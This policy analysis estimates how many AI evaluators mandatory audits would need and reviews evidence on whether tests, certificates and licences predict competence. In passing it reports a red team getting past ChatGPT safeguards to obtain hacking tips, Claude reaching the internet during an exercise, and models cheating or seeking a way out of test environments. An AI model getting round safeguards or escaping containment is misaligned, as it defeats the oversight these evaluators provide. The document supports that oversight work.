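A person-month is one person's full-time work for a month. Suppose the law covers ten developers, each needs two assessments a year, each assessment takes 30 person-months, and an evaluator has ten productive months a year after holidays, illness and training. The assessments would then require 10 × 2 × 30 ÷ 10 = 60 evaluators.

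All four inputs are assumptions. The figure of two assessments a year comes from the FRONTIER AI Act, and ten developers is probably generous for a law that covers only very large ones. The figure of 30 person-months is the least certain, because evaluators rarely publish how long their work took. As a rough guide, METR's November report would have taken 33 person-months if its 11 contributors had each worked on it full-time for three months. They may well have spent less, but they were measuring capabilities, and an audit would also cover safeguards, internal records and staff interviews.

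Narrower tests need far fewer people. Apollo Research told applicants for an engineering job that they would run evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks", or about 26 a year. If all 27 of its technical staff did nothing else for ten months of the year, each campaign would take about ten person-months. The true figure must be lower because many of them do other work. A single attack can take less than a day. The UK institute's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips.

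The table shows how far the answer moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Developers | Assessments a year | Person-months each | Productive months | Evaluators needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audits of five developers | 5 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Short tests twice a year | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Central case | 10 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Evaluators spend half their time building new tests | 10 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 120 |
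| A fresh assessment of six models a year | 10 | 6 | 30 | 10 | 180 |
| Deep audits twice a year | 10 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| Deep audits of six models a year | 10 | 6 | 100 | 10 | 600 |

The number of models matters because Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluators examined. Under that rule, a company that updates its model every two months needs six assessments a year, even though the statute sets six-month intervals. The row in which evaluators spend half their time building tests is also realistic, since models keep outgrowing the existing ones. A deep audit of 100 person-months would occupy about 17 people for the six months between assessments. That much work seems justified, given that Anthropic at first misread its own summer incidents.

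The same formula applies to embedded evaluators. Keeping a team of five at each of ten companies all year would take 600 person-months, the same as the central case, so it would also require 60 evaluators.

METR and Apollo together have 52 technical staff. If half of them could work on mandatory audits, those 26 evaluators would be enough to audit five developers annually, which is roughly what Illinois might require, but less than half of what the central case needs. Government staff are unlikely to fill the gap, because the FRONTIER AI Act gives the work to licensed IVOs and the institutes have their own testing to do. Commercial testers could take on some of it, and the consultancy Accenture is building an evaluation practice with Anthropic. The laws already in force therefore do not obviously create a shortage of evaluators, but the proposed federal law would unless the field at least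 doubled before it took effect.

A shortage of evaluators might not be visible. Legislators can set the number of companies to be assessed and the number of assessments, but the depth of each assessment depends largely on the auditors. An organisation with half the staff it needs can still deliver two reports a year for every client by looking less closely, and readers of the reports might never know.

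### Whether people are the bottleneck

METR's leaders think the main constraint is people. In the article that 金融界 summarised, METR's founder Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would like to be many times larger, but that a shortage of talent was holding it back. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year at the time. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage limited what METR could study, particularly questions about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy if the field were ten times its size.

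Barnes is in a good position to know why METR can't grow, but a bigger METR might not have produced much better evaluations in 2026, because other testers complain about different obstacles. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped the number of requests, so they ran out before they could finish a large test, and adding evaluators would use up the requests sooner.

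Short deadlines make a shortage of people worse. Ten people can do thirty person-months of work in three months. Finishing it in two weeks would take 60 people, even if the work could be divided evenly, and neither METR nor Apollo has that many staff. Evaluators who feel short-handed in the week before a release may mainly be short of time. The same staff could do the work comfortably if the developer gave them access three months earlier. Some evaluators now want to test models during training rather than just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that testing just before release is too late because a misaligned model could do harm before then.

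Tests have also become expensive. Larger ones use more computing power, and some require information that is hard to buy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws. He put the price at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, so five to ten would cost as much as METR's top salary.

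Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all to the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This is persuasive about time and access, because a company that must submit to an audit can't so easily offer the auditor three days and a shared connection. It is less persuasive about cost, since a legal right to test a model would not make unpublished software flaws any cheaper.

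The access problem is also older than the current hiring difficulties. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, wrote in early 2025 that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access and that tighter security would make those limits worse. It was offering grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better evaluations, so money was available to at least some evaluators who lacked access. The UK institute has about £360 million of government funding, but it still has no regulatory power and receives no information about how the leading models are trained, which hiring more people would not change.

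In 2026, a lack of time and access probably limited what evaluators could learn about any one model before its release more than a lack of staff did. Staff shortages had more effect on how many models and companies they could study, and which questions they had to leave alone. These shortages should matter more as the rules take effect, because mandatory audits and embedded evaluators are supposed to provide the time and access that testers now lack, and using them will take people. That may take a while, since disputes about publication, information and time have already arisen over the September commitments, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

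### Pay and the wider supply of AI skills

A shortage of evaluators should push up pay, as it would in cybersecurity, but METR's salaries are hard to interpret. The top salary it advertised in August was, if anything, lower than in an older advertisement, which offered between $209,000 and $555,000. The two advertisements may have been for different jobs, but METR does not seem to be raising its offers sharply to attract the people it wants.

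Higher salaries might not help much. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its pay was similar to that of the AI companies but that it could not offer shares. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth more than $22 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. METR could therefore be losing candidates over money even if, as Barnes says, it has enough for salaries.

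Other employers pay less. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an undated advertisement, offers £100,000 to £200,000. The UK institute's limit of £145,000 is high for a civil servant, but according to the Times, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Governments also put off candidates for reasons other than pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

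This resembles what RAND found in cybersecurity, where employers struggled to hire qualified people at wages they considered reasonable. Many of the people METR wants already work for the companies it evaluates. Painter thinks more of them would move if there were clear rules or an agreed industry standard, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Some already have. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move to METR in September. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. If 5% of them became outside evaluators, that would be 65 people, more than METR's and Apollo's technical staff combined. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up shares, though, so 5% may be optimistic.

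Evaluators recruited from AI companies have knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also have friends and former colleagues at those companies. Gyges objects that METR's staff have close social ties to Anthropic, that METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Hiring another hundred people would address the complaint about staffing but none of these objections. Kalkar and colleagues likewise warn that many of the few qualified evaluators work for AI companies, either on staff or under contract. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would therefore reduce the number of eligible evaluators just as the law required more of them.

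None of this implies a general shortage of AI workers. During the Biden administration, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found little evidence of a large, urgent gap in AI skills. It thought any shortage was probably limited to a few highly specialised roles, such as research scientists. The supply of software developers and data scientists was already responding to demand, and CSET saw no sign of a gap in less technical jobs such as project management.

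CSET's finding fits the evidence from METR, although CSET studied the whole US market, where a few hundred evaluators would barely affect the results, and AI has since changed what employers want from programmers. Evaluation organisations can probably hire enough software engineers to build and maintain test environments. They struggle to find people with the skills of a research scientist who are willing to forgo the shares that come with such a job, and training programmes for the general AI workforce would produce few such people.

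## Whether certifications and tests predict competence

Hiring AI evaluators, or requiring by law that auditors be competent, depends on some way to tell who is competent, usually a certificate or a test. About a century of psychological research has found that good tests predict job performance moderately well. The evidence on security certificates is weaker, and much of it concerns careers rather than competence.

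### Measuring predictive validity

Predictive validity is the correlation between people's scores when they apply for a job and their later performance in it. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In the simplest study, an employer tests all its applicants, hires some, and compares their scores with supervisors' ratings a year later.

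The employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If a company hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, the spread of scores among its hires is only 60% of the spread among everyone who applied, as the psychologist Paul Sackett and his co-authors calculate in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). If the test had a validity of .40 among all the applicants, the company would find a correlation of only about .25 among its new staff. Psychologists call this range restriction. They correct for it by comparing the spread of scores among applicants and employees, then estimating the correlation they would have found if the company had hired everyone.

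Requiring a certificate can cause a more extreme version of the problem. If a bank hires only analysts who hold the CISSP, it has no analysts without the certificate for comparison, and no correction can make up for that, so the bank can't learn from its own staff whether the requirement was worth having.

Many researchers avoid the year's wait by testing people who already work for the employer, which is called a concurrent study. The employer usually selected these people by some other method, such as an interview, and this narrows the spread of test scores much less than selecting on the test itself would. Sackett and colleagues show that even if the old method correlated at .50 with the new test, the spread would stay at 90% or more of its original size unless the employer had hired fewer than about one applicant in ten.

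Supervisors' ratings are a separate problem. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, which lowers the observed correlation between scores and performance. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of .60, an observed correlation of .31 becomes .40. The corrected figure therefore depends on which reliability researchers use. Ratings of managers are less reliable than average, at about .46, and using that figure raised the estimated validity of assessment centres (sets of simulated tasks, used mostly to choose managers) from .29 to .33.

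### How well selection methods work

The standard reference used to be a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, with more than 6,500 citations. It put the validity of work samples, structured interviews and cognitive ability tests above .50. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job. In a structured interview, every candidate answers comparable questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme.

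Sackett and his co-authors found a mistake in how researchers had reached many of these figures. Only studies that test applicants can measure range restriction directly, and in those studies it is often severe. Researchers had applied the large correction from those studies to all the others, although about 80% of the total were concurrent studies, in which the spread had probably narrowed very little. In their 2022 re-analysis, Sackett and his co-authors made no correction where they found no sound basis for one. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The last column of this table gives the validity that a method exceeds in about nine settings out of ten.

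| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job-knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Scored questionnaires about a person's background | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
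| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

The top-ranked methods mostly test for a particular job rather than for general qualities such as intelligence or conscientiousness. Years of experience, which security employers value highly, predict almost nothing. That finding probably reflects the difference between five years and ten more than the difference between some experience and none.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, it ranged from .18 to .66 in the middle 80% of settings, so an employer that adopts them might get an excellent method or a poor one. Part of the difference comes from how carefully employers design and run the procedure. Assessment centres, for example, predicted performance better when psychologists and managers judged candidates together than when either group judged them alone.

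The lower estimates make little difference when employers combine several hiring methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated a validity of .61 for six common methods used together, including structured interviews, background questionnaires and cognitive ability tests, compared with .66 under the older estimates. Without cognitive ability tests, the new figure fell only to .56.

### The dispute over the corrections

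Several prominent researchers disagree with Sackett's advice against correcting studies of current employees for range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) object in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, and Ones and Viswesvaran in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Sackett and his co-authors accept that range restriction can matter in such studies, but they argue that this requires the old selection method and the new test to correlate above .70 and the employer to have hired no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

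In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes cite an older analysis that found uncorrected validities for cognitive tests of .23 in studies of applicants and .21 in studies of current employees. If range restriction were much worse among applicants, their figure should have been lower. This counts against Sackett's position, although the two kinds of study differ in other ways that could offset the effect of range restriction. For instance, applicants have more reason to try hard on a test than current employees do.

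Cucina and Hayes's better argument is about what counts as performance. Most of the estimates in the table rest on supervisors' ratings, which correlate at only about .20 with how well people do in simulations of their work, or .35 after corrections. In one set of older data, cognitive ability had a validity of .27 against supervisors' ratings and .49 against hands-on performance tests; neither figure is corrected for range restriction. Sackett replies that a hands-on test shows what people can do at their best, for a short time, with someone watching, as when a soldier has to repair a broken radio in front of an observer with a checklist. A rating is supposed to reflect months of ordinary work, which also depends on effort and on getting along with colleagues.

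Both sides seem to be right, so a test's validity depends on which kind of performance it is meant to predict. An AI evaluation organisation might care most about peak performance when it hires someone to break a model's safeguards, and about ordinary performance when it hires someone to read thousands of transcripts without getting careless.

More recent data favour the lower estimates, at least for hiring today. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a validity of only .22 for cognitive ability in studies from this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, examined 649 results from four periods and found that the correction for range restriction is now minimal in about three-quarters of cases. They attribute the decline in range restriction mainly to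 education. Because employers increasingly demand degrees, applicants for a given job have become more alike in ability, which leaves less variation for a test to detect. That would make the older, higher figures partly correct for their time. Critics still dispute the lower estimates, and in 2025 six of them, including Cucina, Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

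The explanation from education applies especially strongly to AI evaluation. METR recruits from leading PhD programmes, where nearly everyone would do well on a reasoning test, so it would probably learn little from giving one.

Even the higher estimates leave most of the variation in performance unexplained. A test accounts for a share of that variation equal to the square of its validity, which is 26% for the old figure of .51 and 16% for .40.

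### What a test adds during a shortage

The benefit of a test also depends on how many applicants the employer can afford to reject. Psychologists express this with a simple formula:

average gain = validity × average standard score of those selected

A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which someone is above or below the average applicant. The formula works because the correlation is the slope of the line that predicts performance from test scores when both are in standard units. With a validity of .40, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform 0.4 standard deviations above average on the job. The gain is relative to picking applicants at random.

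If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average, equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share hired. For an employer that takes the top 20%, that is 0.28 ÷ 0.20 = 1.40. With a validity of .40, the average gain is 0.40 × 1.40 = 0.56 standard deviations, and a person that far above average outperforms about 71% of applicants. For an employer that takes the top 80%, the cut-off is equally far below the average, where the curve has the same height, so the average score is 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 0.35. The gain is then only 0.14 standard deviations, and a person at that level outperforms about 56% of applicants.

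The table gives the gain at three levels of validity: .23 (roughly that of cognitive ability tests in this century), .40 (job-knowledge tests), and .61 (the combination of six methods).

| Share of applicants hired | Average standard score | Gain at .23 | Gain at .40 | Gain at .61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
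| 80% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

A test helps least when a shortage forces employers to hire nearly everyone who applies. An employer that hires four out of five applicants gains less from the best combination of selection methods than an employer that hires one in five gains from a mediocre test.

More applicants would help more than a better test. Suppose an organisation has 20 jobs and 25 applicants, and its test has a validity of .40. Raising the validity to .61 would increase its average gain from 0.14 to 0.21. Keeping the same test but attracting 100 applicants would increase the gain to 0.56, provided the extra 75 are as good on average as the first 25. They may well not be in AI evaluation, where the most suitable people already have jobs at AI companies.

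Whatever the average gain, it may be worth testing everyone just to turn away the worst few, because one careless engineer can let a model out of its test environment.

RAND thought the real shortage in cybersecurity was in the top 1 to 5% of the workforce, and tests are not very good at finding such people either. If an employer uses a test with a validity of .40 and accepts the top 20% of scorers, it will accept only about half of the applicants who would have been in the top 5% on the job, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. About one in eight of the people it accepts will be that good. This is better than the one in twenty it would get by picking at random, but rejecting half of the best candidates would hurt a field this small.

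### What security certificates show

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* (2026) surveyed 1,533 people with at least one security certificate that wasn't tied to a particular company's products. Of these, 67% said such certificates had been very impactful in their careers, and 68% said the same of hands-on work experience. On pay, 67% said their certificates had led to an increase. But all the respondents held certificates, so the survey can't show how similar people fared without one. Most were also successful, since 91% of those with jobs were in managerial roles.

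The survey didn't measure performance. Its list of ten possible benefits includes knowledge, credibility, pay and promotion, but nothing about doing the job better. A mistake in the report obscures this. The chart shows that 69% had improved their ability to "compete for roles or projects", but the text says "complete". ISC2's *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications*, a web page that summarises the research, lists "job performance" among the reported improvements, possibly because of this mistake.

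Certificates could raise pay without any effect on performance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, the recruiter David Gadd said that many companies use software to screen applications for key terms. An applicant with the necessary five years of experience but no CISSP may be rejected before anyone reads the application. In that case the certificate is worth money to its holder, even if the rejected applicant would have done the job just as well.

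Salary figures have the same weakness. The magazine gives ranges, which it calls purely indicative, of $70,000 to $157,000 for jobs associated with Security+, an entry-level certificate from CompTIA, and $80,000 to $217,000 for the CISSP. Since the CISSP requires five years of experience, part of the difference is presumably pay for experience. To find the premium for the certificate itself, researchers would have to compare holders with non-holders who have similar experience and jobs. It would be even better to compare people who barely passed the exam with people who barely failed, because the two groups have nearly the same skill. If those who passed earned much more, employers would be paying for the certificate itself.

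Studies of hiring show what employers ask for, which is again different from what predicts good work. Hamdan, Altindal and Chan-Tin, in *Important Factors in Obtaining a Job in Cybersecurity in the United States*, surveyed 26 people in 2025, including seven hiring managers. All seven managers called a certificate essential or very essential, and four preferred candidates with at least five certificates. Asked to choose between certificates and work experience, six insisted on both, and none chose certificates alone. Seven managers recruited for the survey largely through social media can't represent a whole industry, but their answers fit Gadd's account, in which employers use certificates to narrow down applicants and then choose on other grounds.

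James and Callen (2018) wrote in *Cybersecurity Certifications Matter* that there was no consensus on whether certified staff do better work. Their own evidence came from interviews with 12 people in a researcher's professional network. One of them recalled the "paper certs" of the late 1990s, when people memorised enough to pass an exam and the certificate was little evidence that they could do the job.

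Certificates can still be useful, because an exam that covers the right material is a job-knowledge test, and those have an average validity of about .40. But that average comes from tests that employers or researchers had checked against job performance. A certifying body that wants to claim that figure for its own exam should check the exam the same way, and include people who failed it.

### Multiple-choice and hands-on exams

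A common remedy for certificates that don't reflect practical skill is to make candidates do the work in the exam. The exam for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a certificate for penetration testers, gives candidates up to 23 hours and 45 minutes on a simulated network. It costs at least $1,499, compared with $404 for Security+.

A discussion paper from NICE (2024), the cybersecurity education programme at NIST, explains why practical exams are expensive. Multiple-choice questions let a certifying body test many people cheaply, but they mainly show what candidates know. For a practical exam, someone has to choose a task, such as identifying an attacker's methods, build a realistic setting for it and decide what counts as a good answer. The examiners then have to check that the candidate did the work and that another expert would give it a similar mark. All this work is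 for a single task, and NICE's example job has nearly 30 tasks.

The general evidence doesn't show that hands-on exams predict performance better than written ones. In the re-analysis by Sackett and his co-authors, work samples had an average validity of .33 and job-knowledge tests .40. The ranges overlap a great deal, so this doesn't establish that written exams are better. The difference may partly reflect the reliance on supervisors' ratings, which agree poorly with people's results in simulations. NICE's paper doesn't settle the matter for cybersecurity. It states that its contributors are biased towards believing that education and training work, and acknowledges that current practice may lack reportable evidence on whether the assessments work.

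Employers value security competitions less than certificates. In these competitions, often called "capture the flag", players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. In the survey by Hamdan and colleagues, 57% thought competitions were helpful but not necessary. Every respondent asked about employer encouragement said their employer encouraged certificates, and none said their employer encouraged competing. These answers reflect employers' opinions and don't measure how well winners do at work. Competitions test the ability to find what others have missed, which RAND identified as the scarce skill. But an evaluator testing a new model lacks two advantages that players have: every puzzle has a solution that its author put there, and players know when they have found it.

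### Stronger evidence from medicine

Unlike most fields, medicine has an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the doctor. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared two measures of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States with what happened to patients in 455,120 hospital stays from 2017 to 2019. The measures were each doctor's score on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam and the ratings supervisors gave at the end of training. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients, so that a doctor wouldn't look worse for treating sicker people.

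Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. Patients of the top-scoring doctors were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. Over 30 days, they were 3.5% less likely to die, and there was no difference in readmissions.

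The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher death rate than patients of poorly rated ones, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so the ratings may have been unrelated to deaths. Even the ratings of medical knowledge, the quality closest to what the exam tests, showed no link.

Supervisors' opinions may be a poor check on whether a test measures competence. In the study by Gray and colleagues, an exam predicted patients' outcomes better than ratings from supervisors who had worked with the doctors for years. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review of studies of the US medical licensing exams, reports that in family medicine the scores predicted later exam results but had no correlation with supervisors' ratings. The ratings could be the poor measure there too,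 as the Gray study suggests, although the review's finding alone could also mean that the exams measure a talent for exams.

The results need some caution, partly because Gray works for ABIM, which sells the exam. The study found an association, though ABIM's press release, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), claimed that one could "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good outcomes for patients. Doctors who score well may differ in other ways, such as diligence, so studying harder for the exam might not save any patients. An association is still enough for an employer that only wants to choose between two doctors.

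A later study supports the finding. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its newer test, an open-book assessment of up to 30 questions every three months. Patients of the top quarter of scorers had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of the bottom quarter. But the researchers used patients from the two years before the doctors took the test, so the study can't show that scores predict later outcomes.

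A certificate is a weaker signal than the score behind it, because it doesn't distinguish the best candidate from one who barely passed. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews older comparisons of certified and uncertified doctors, which had mixed results. In a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks, certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended treatment, but their patients were no less likely to die. Another study of heart attacks found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients. A certifying body for AI evaluators could preserve some of the information that a pass mark discards by publishing scores or grades.

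### Licensing and the quality of services

A bad requirement does more damage in a licence than in a certificate, because employers can't ignore a licence. The clearest test comes from US public accountants, whose licence used to require 120 credit hours of education. States raised this to 150 hours, in effect adding a fifth year of study, but at different times, so researchers could compare states that had adopted the rule with those that hadn't yet.

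Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, found that the rule reduced the number of people who entered the profession, strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the rule did no better in the labour market than the others, left public accounting at about the same rate and had similar writing skills. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that the fall in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates, apparently because of the cost of the extra year. Barrios's measures of quality are indirect and don't include audit errors. But the rule required more time in education, not a higher exam score, and time in education is a poor substitute for evidence of skill.

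Home repairs show a similar pattern. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024; working paper 2020) studied an online platform where customers hire tradespeople. Customers paid more attention to reviews and prices than to whether the platform had verified a licence. In states with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and fewer tradespeople competed for the work, but customers were no more satisfied.

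Customer satisfaction is a limited test, since a homeowner can see crooked tiles but not dangerous wiring. Licensing might prevent hidden faults without affecting reviews. Client satisfaction with AI audits would have the same limitation, because readers can judge whether a report is clear but usually not whether the auditor missed something. This is a good argument for some outside check on auditors, but it doesn't show that a licence would be an effective one.

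### Judging evaluators without an agreed measure

Validating a test for AI evaluators requires knowing which evaluators are good, and there is no agreed way to judge that. A test for doctors can be checked against records of which patients died, but an AI evaluator's findings are harder to check. A finding that a model can't help with a cyberattack may only reflect poor elicitation. Even if the model later helps someone with an attack, that wouldn't necessarily show the evaluator did poor work, because the attacker may have had tools or time that the evaluator didn't.

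The obvious substitute is to ask the evaluator's manager. Managers can probably judge whether someone writes clearly and finishes on time, but it is much less certain that they can tell who would have found a hidden ability. Given the results from medicine, an evaluation organisation should be wary of dropping a test because its scores disagree with managers' opinions.

The field is also too small for a conventional study. If a test has a validity of .40 but range restriction reduces the correlation among hires to .25, researchers would need to follow about 120 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. The best-known outside evaluators have about 150 technical staff in total. With 50 hires, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .25 would run from just below zero to about .49, so the test could be useless or excellent. Organisations could study enough people by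 using the same test and pooling their results, and they would learn more if they sometimes hired people with middling scores.

The test might be out of date by the time such a study finished, because elicitation methods change much faster than cardiology does. ABIM's quarterly questions are probably a better model for this field than a one-time exam, but somebody would have to keep writing new questions, and the people best able to do so are the evaluators who are already in short supply.

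Exams for individuals would also do little to prevent failures that can't be attributed to any one person. Claude reached the internet during Irregular's exercises because of a misunderstanding between two companies, both of which presumably employed people who could have passed an exam on network isolation.

The advantage of methods built around the particular job carries over best to AI evaluation. An evaluation organisation could give applicants a real transcript in which a model cheats and ask how they would score the run, or use a structured interview about a test that went wrong. The general evidence makes either method a sensible choice for hiring, but it is not enough to justify a law that bars everyone who fails.

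## Certifying evaluators and accrediting their organisations

Around 2010, when US employers were struggling to hire security staff, officials and researchers argued over whether cybersecurity should become a formal profession like medicine. *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity* (2010), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted an estimate that the country had about 1,000 people with the necessary specialised skills and needed 10,000 to 30,000. The report's commission thought that existing certificates made matters worse by creating a "dangerously false sense of security". Employers and staff were paying for credentials that had not been shown to make anyone better at dealing with security risks. The exams mostly tested whether people could document compliance with policy rather than whether they could stop an attack.

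The commission nevertheless wanted more certification, with harder exams and a supervised practical part. It compared cybersecurity to medicine in the 19th century, when many practitioners were self-taught and only some of them were competent.

In *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*, a post to a security mailing list, Zalewski (2010) agreed that the certificates of the time were probably bad but found it bizarre to treat this as an argument for a federal certification programme. Geer (2010), a member of the commission, replied that he didn't like certification either, but that it was coming. He argued that demand for security expertise exceeded supply, and that this "makes the charlatan fraction rise".

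Hord Tipton, who then ran the certifying body ISC2, defended its CISSP certificate by complaining that people took it as proof of all-round expertise, although ISC2 did not market it that way (Hoover, 2010, *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications*). Even if that is true, a certificate can mislead employers if most of them read more into it than the exam supports.

Three years later, the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) advised against making the whole field a profession. Its committee thought cybersecurity was too varied and changing too quickly, and that barriers to entry would do harm while employers were short of staff. Committee member Ronald Sanders said that professionalising the entire field "would likely be counterproductive", as Ballenstedt reported for Nextgov. The committee also worried that employers who relied too heavily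 on certificates would screen out self-taught hackers, who include some of the most skilled people in the field.

Neither report had good evidence on whether certified people did better work. The National Research Council had agreed to look at ways of assessing performance but left them out because nobody discussed them at the committee's workshops.

### Whether AI evaluation is ready to become a profession

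The committee recommended professionalising an occupation only if it was well defined and stable, if its workforce had shortcomings that professional standards could help remedy, and if the benefits outweighed the costs. It gave more detailed criteria for each condition, and AI evaluation does badly on most of them.

A stable occupation needs stable knowledge and skills, but some of what evaluators need to know changes quickly. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in 2025, and by June 2026 a model's abilities had exceeded the range the measure could capture. Anthropic rewrote its requirements for cyber tests after the incidents of that summer. Statistics, network isolation and interviewing change more slowly and will probably look much the same in five years.

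Evaluators' roles are as unsettled as the skills they need. One evaluator may be a biologist who writes threat models, another an engineer who builds test environments, and a third a former financial auditor who reads incident logs. An exam that suited one of them would be a poor test of the other two. The committee had the same concern about cybersecurity and advised deciding on certification separately for each occupation.

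It also looked for career ladders, since professions usually attach qualifications to particular steps, as medicine does with junior doctors and consultants. An organisation with 25 technical staff has few such steps.

The lack of agreed ethical standards would be the easiest gap to fill. Many of the questions are familiar from accounting, such as whether people may evaluate a company whose shares they own. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that would exclude anyone who holds such shares directly, or whose immediate family does.

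The case for professional standards is stronger when it comes to shortcomings in the workforce. Several testers lost control of their tests in 2026, which suggests a lack of skill, and disputes over evaluators' ties to AI companies raise questions about legitimacy. The committee, however, asked for shortcomings that professional standards could remedy. An ethical code might help with conflicts of interest, but an exam would not have cleared up the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access.

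The main drawback of a certification requirement is that it could reduce the supply of evaluators. METR and Apollo Research have 52 technical staff between them, so keeping out only ten people would be equivalent to losing almost a fifth of that number. Those kept out might well be the best candidates, because a researcher with offers from three AI companies has little reason to spend a month revising for an exam.

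The committee also warned of false certainty about who is suited to a job. That risk is greater for AI audits than for most security work, because a reader who can't judge the testing will tend to rely on the auditor's credentials. Finally, the committee warned that a standard may be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it, or may discourage people from learning anything that isn't in it. Evaluators who trained for an exam written in 2024 would have learned little about containing a model that looks for its own way onto the internet.

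By these criteria, requiring every evaluator to hold a certificate would be premature. A voluntary certificate for a narrow job, such as securing a test environment, is easier to defend. The committee itself suggested that governments might at first encourage professional standards rather than require them.

### Who qualifies under the new laws

US state laws and bills call for evidence of expertise and independence, but do not require evaluators to pass an exam. They leave most of the details to officials.

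| Measure | Whom it covers | What they have to show | Grounds for losing their status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want to be designated as IVOs | Technical expertise, sound methods and independence | Poor standards or records, conflicts of interest, false statements, weak cybersecurity |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits from 2029 | Registration and independence | Breaking the law's rules on conduct |
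| Connecticut pilot | Up to five IVOs | Their own definitions of acceptable risk, measures, methods and staff qualifications | Ineffective checks, lack of independence, or harm that exposes a flaw in the programme |
| Ohio HB 628 (a bill) | Organisations that want a voluntary licence | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods | Compromised independence or obsolete methods |

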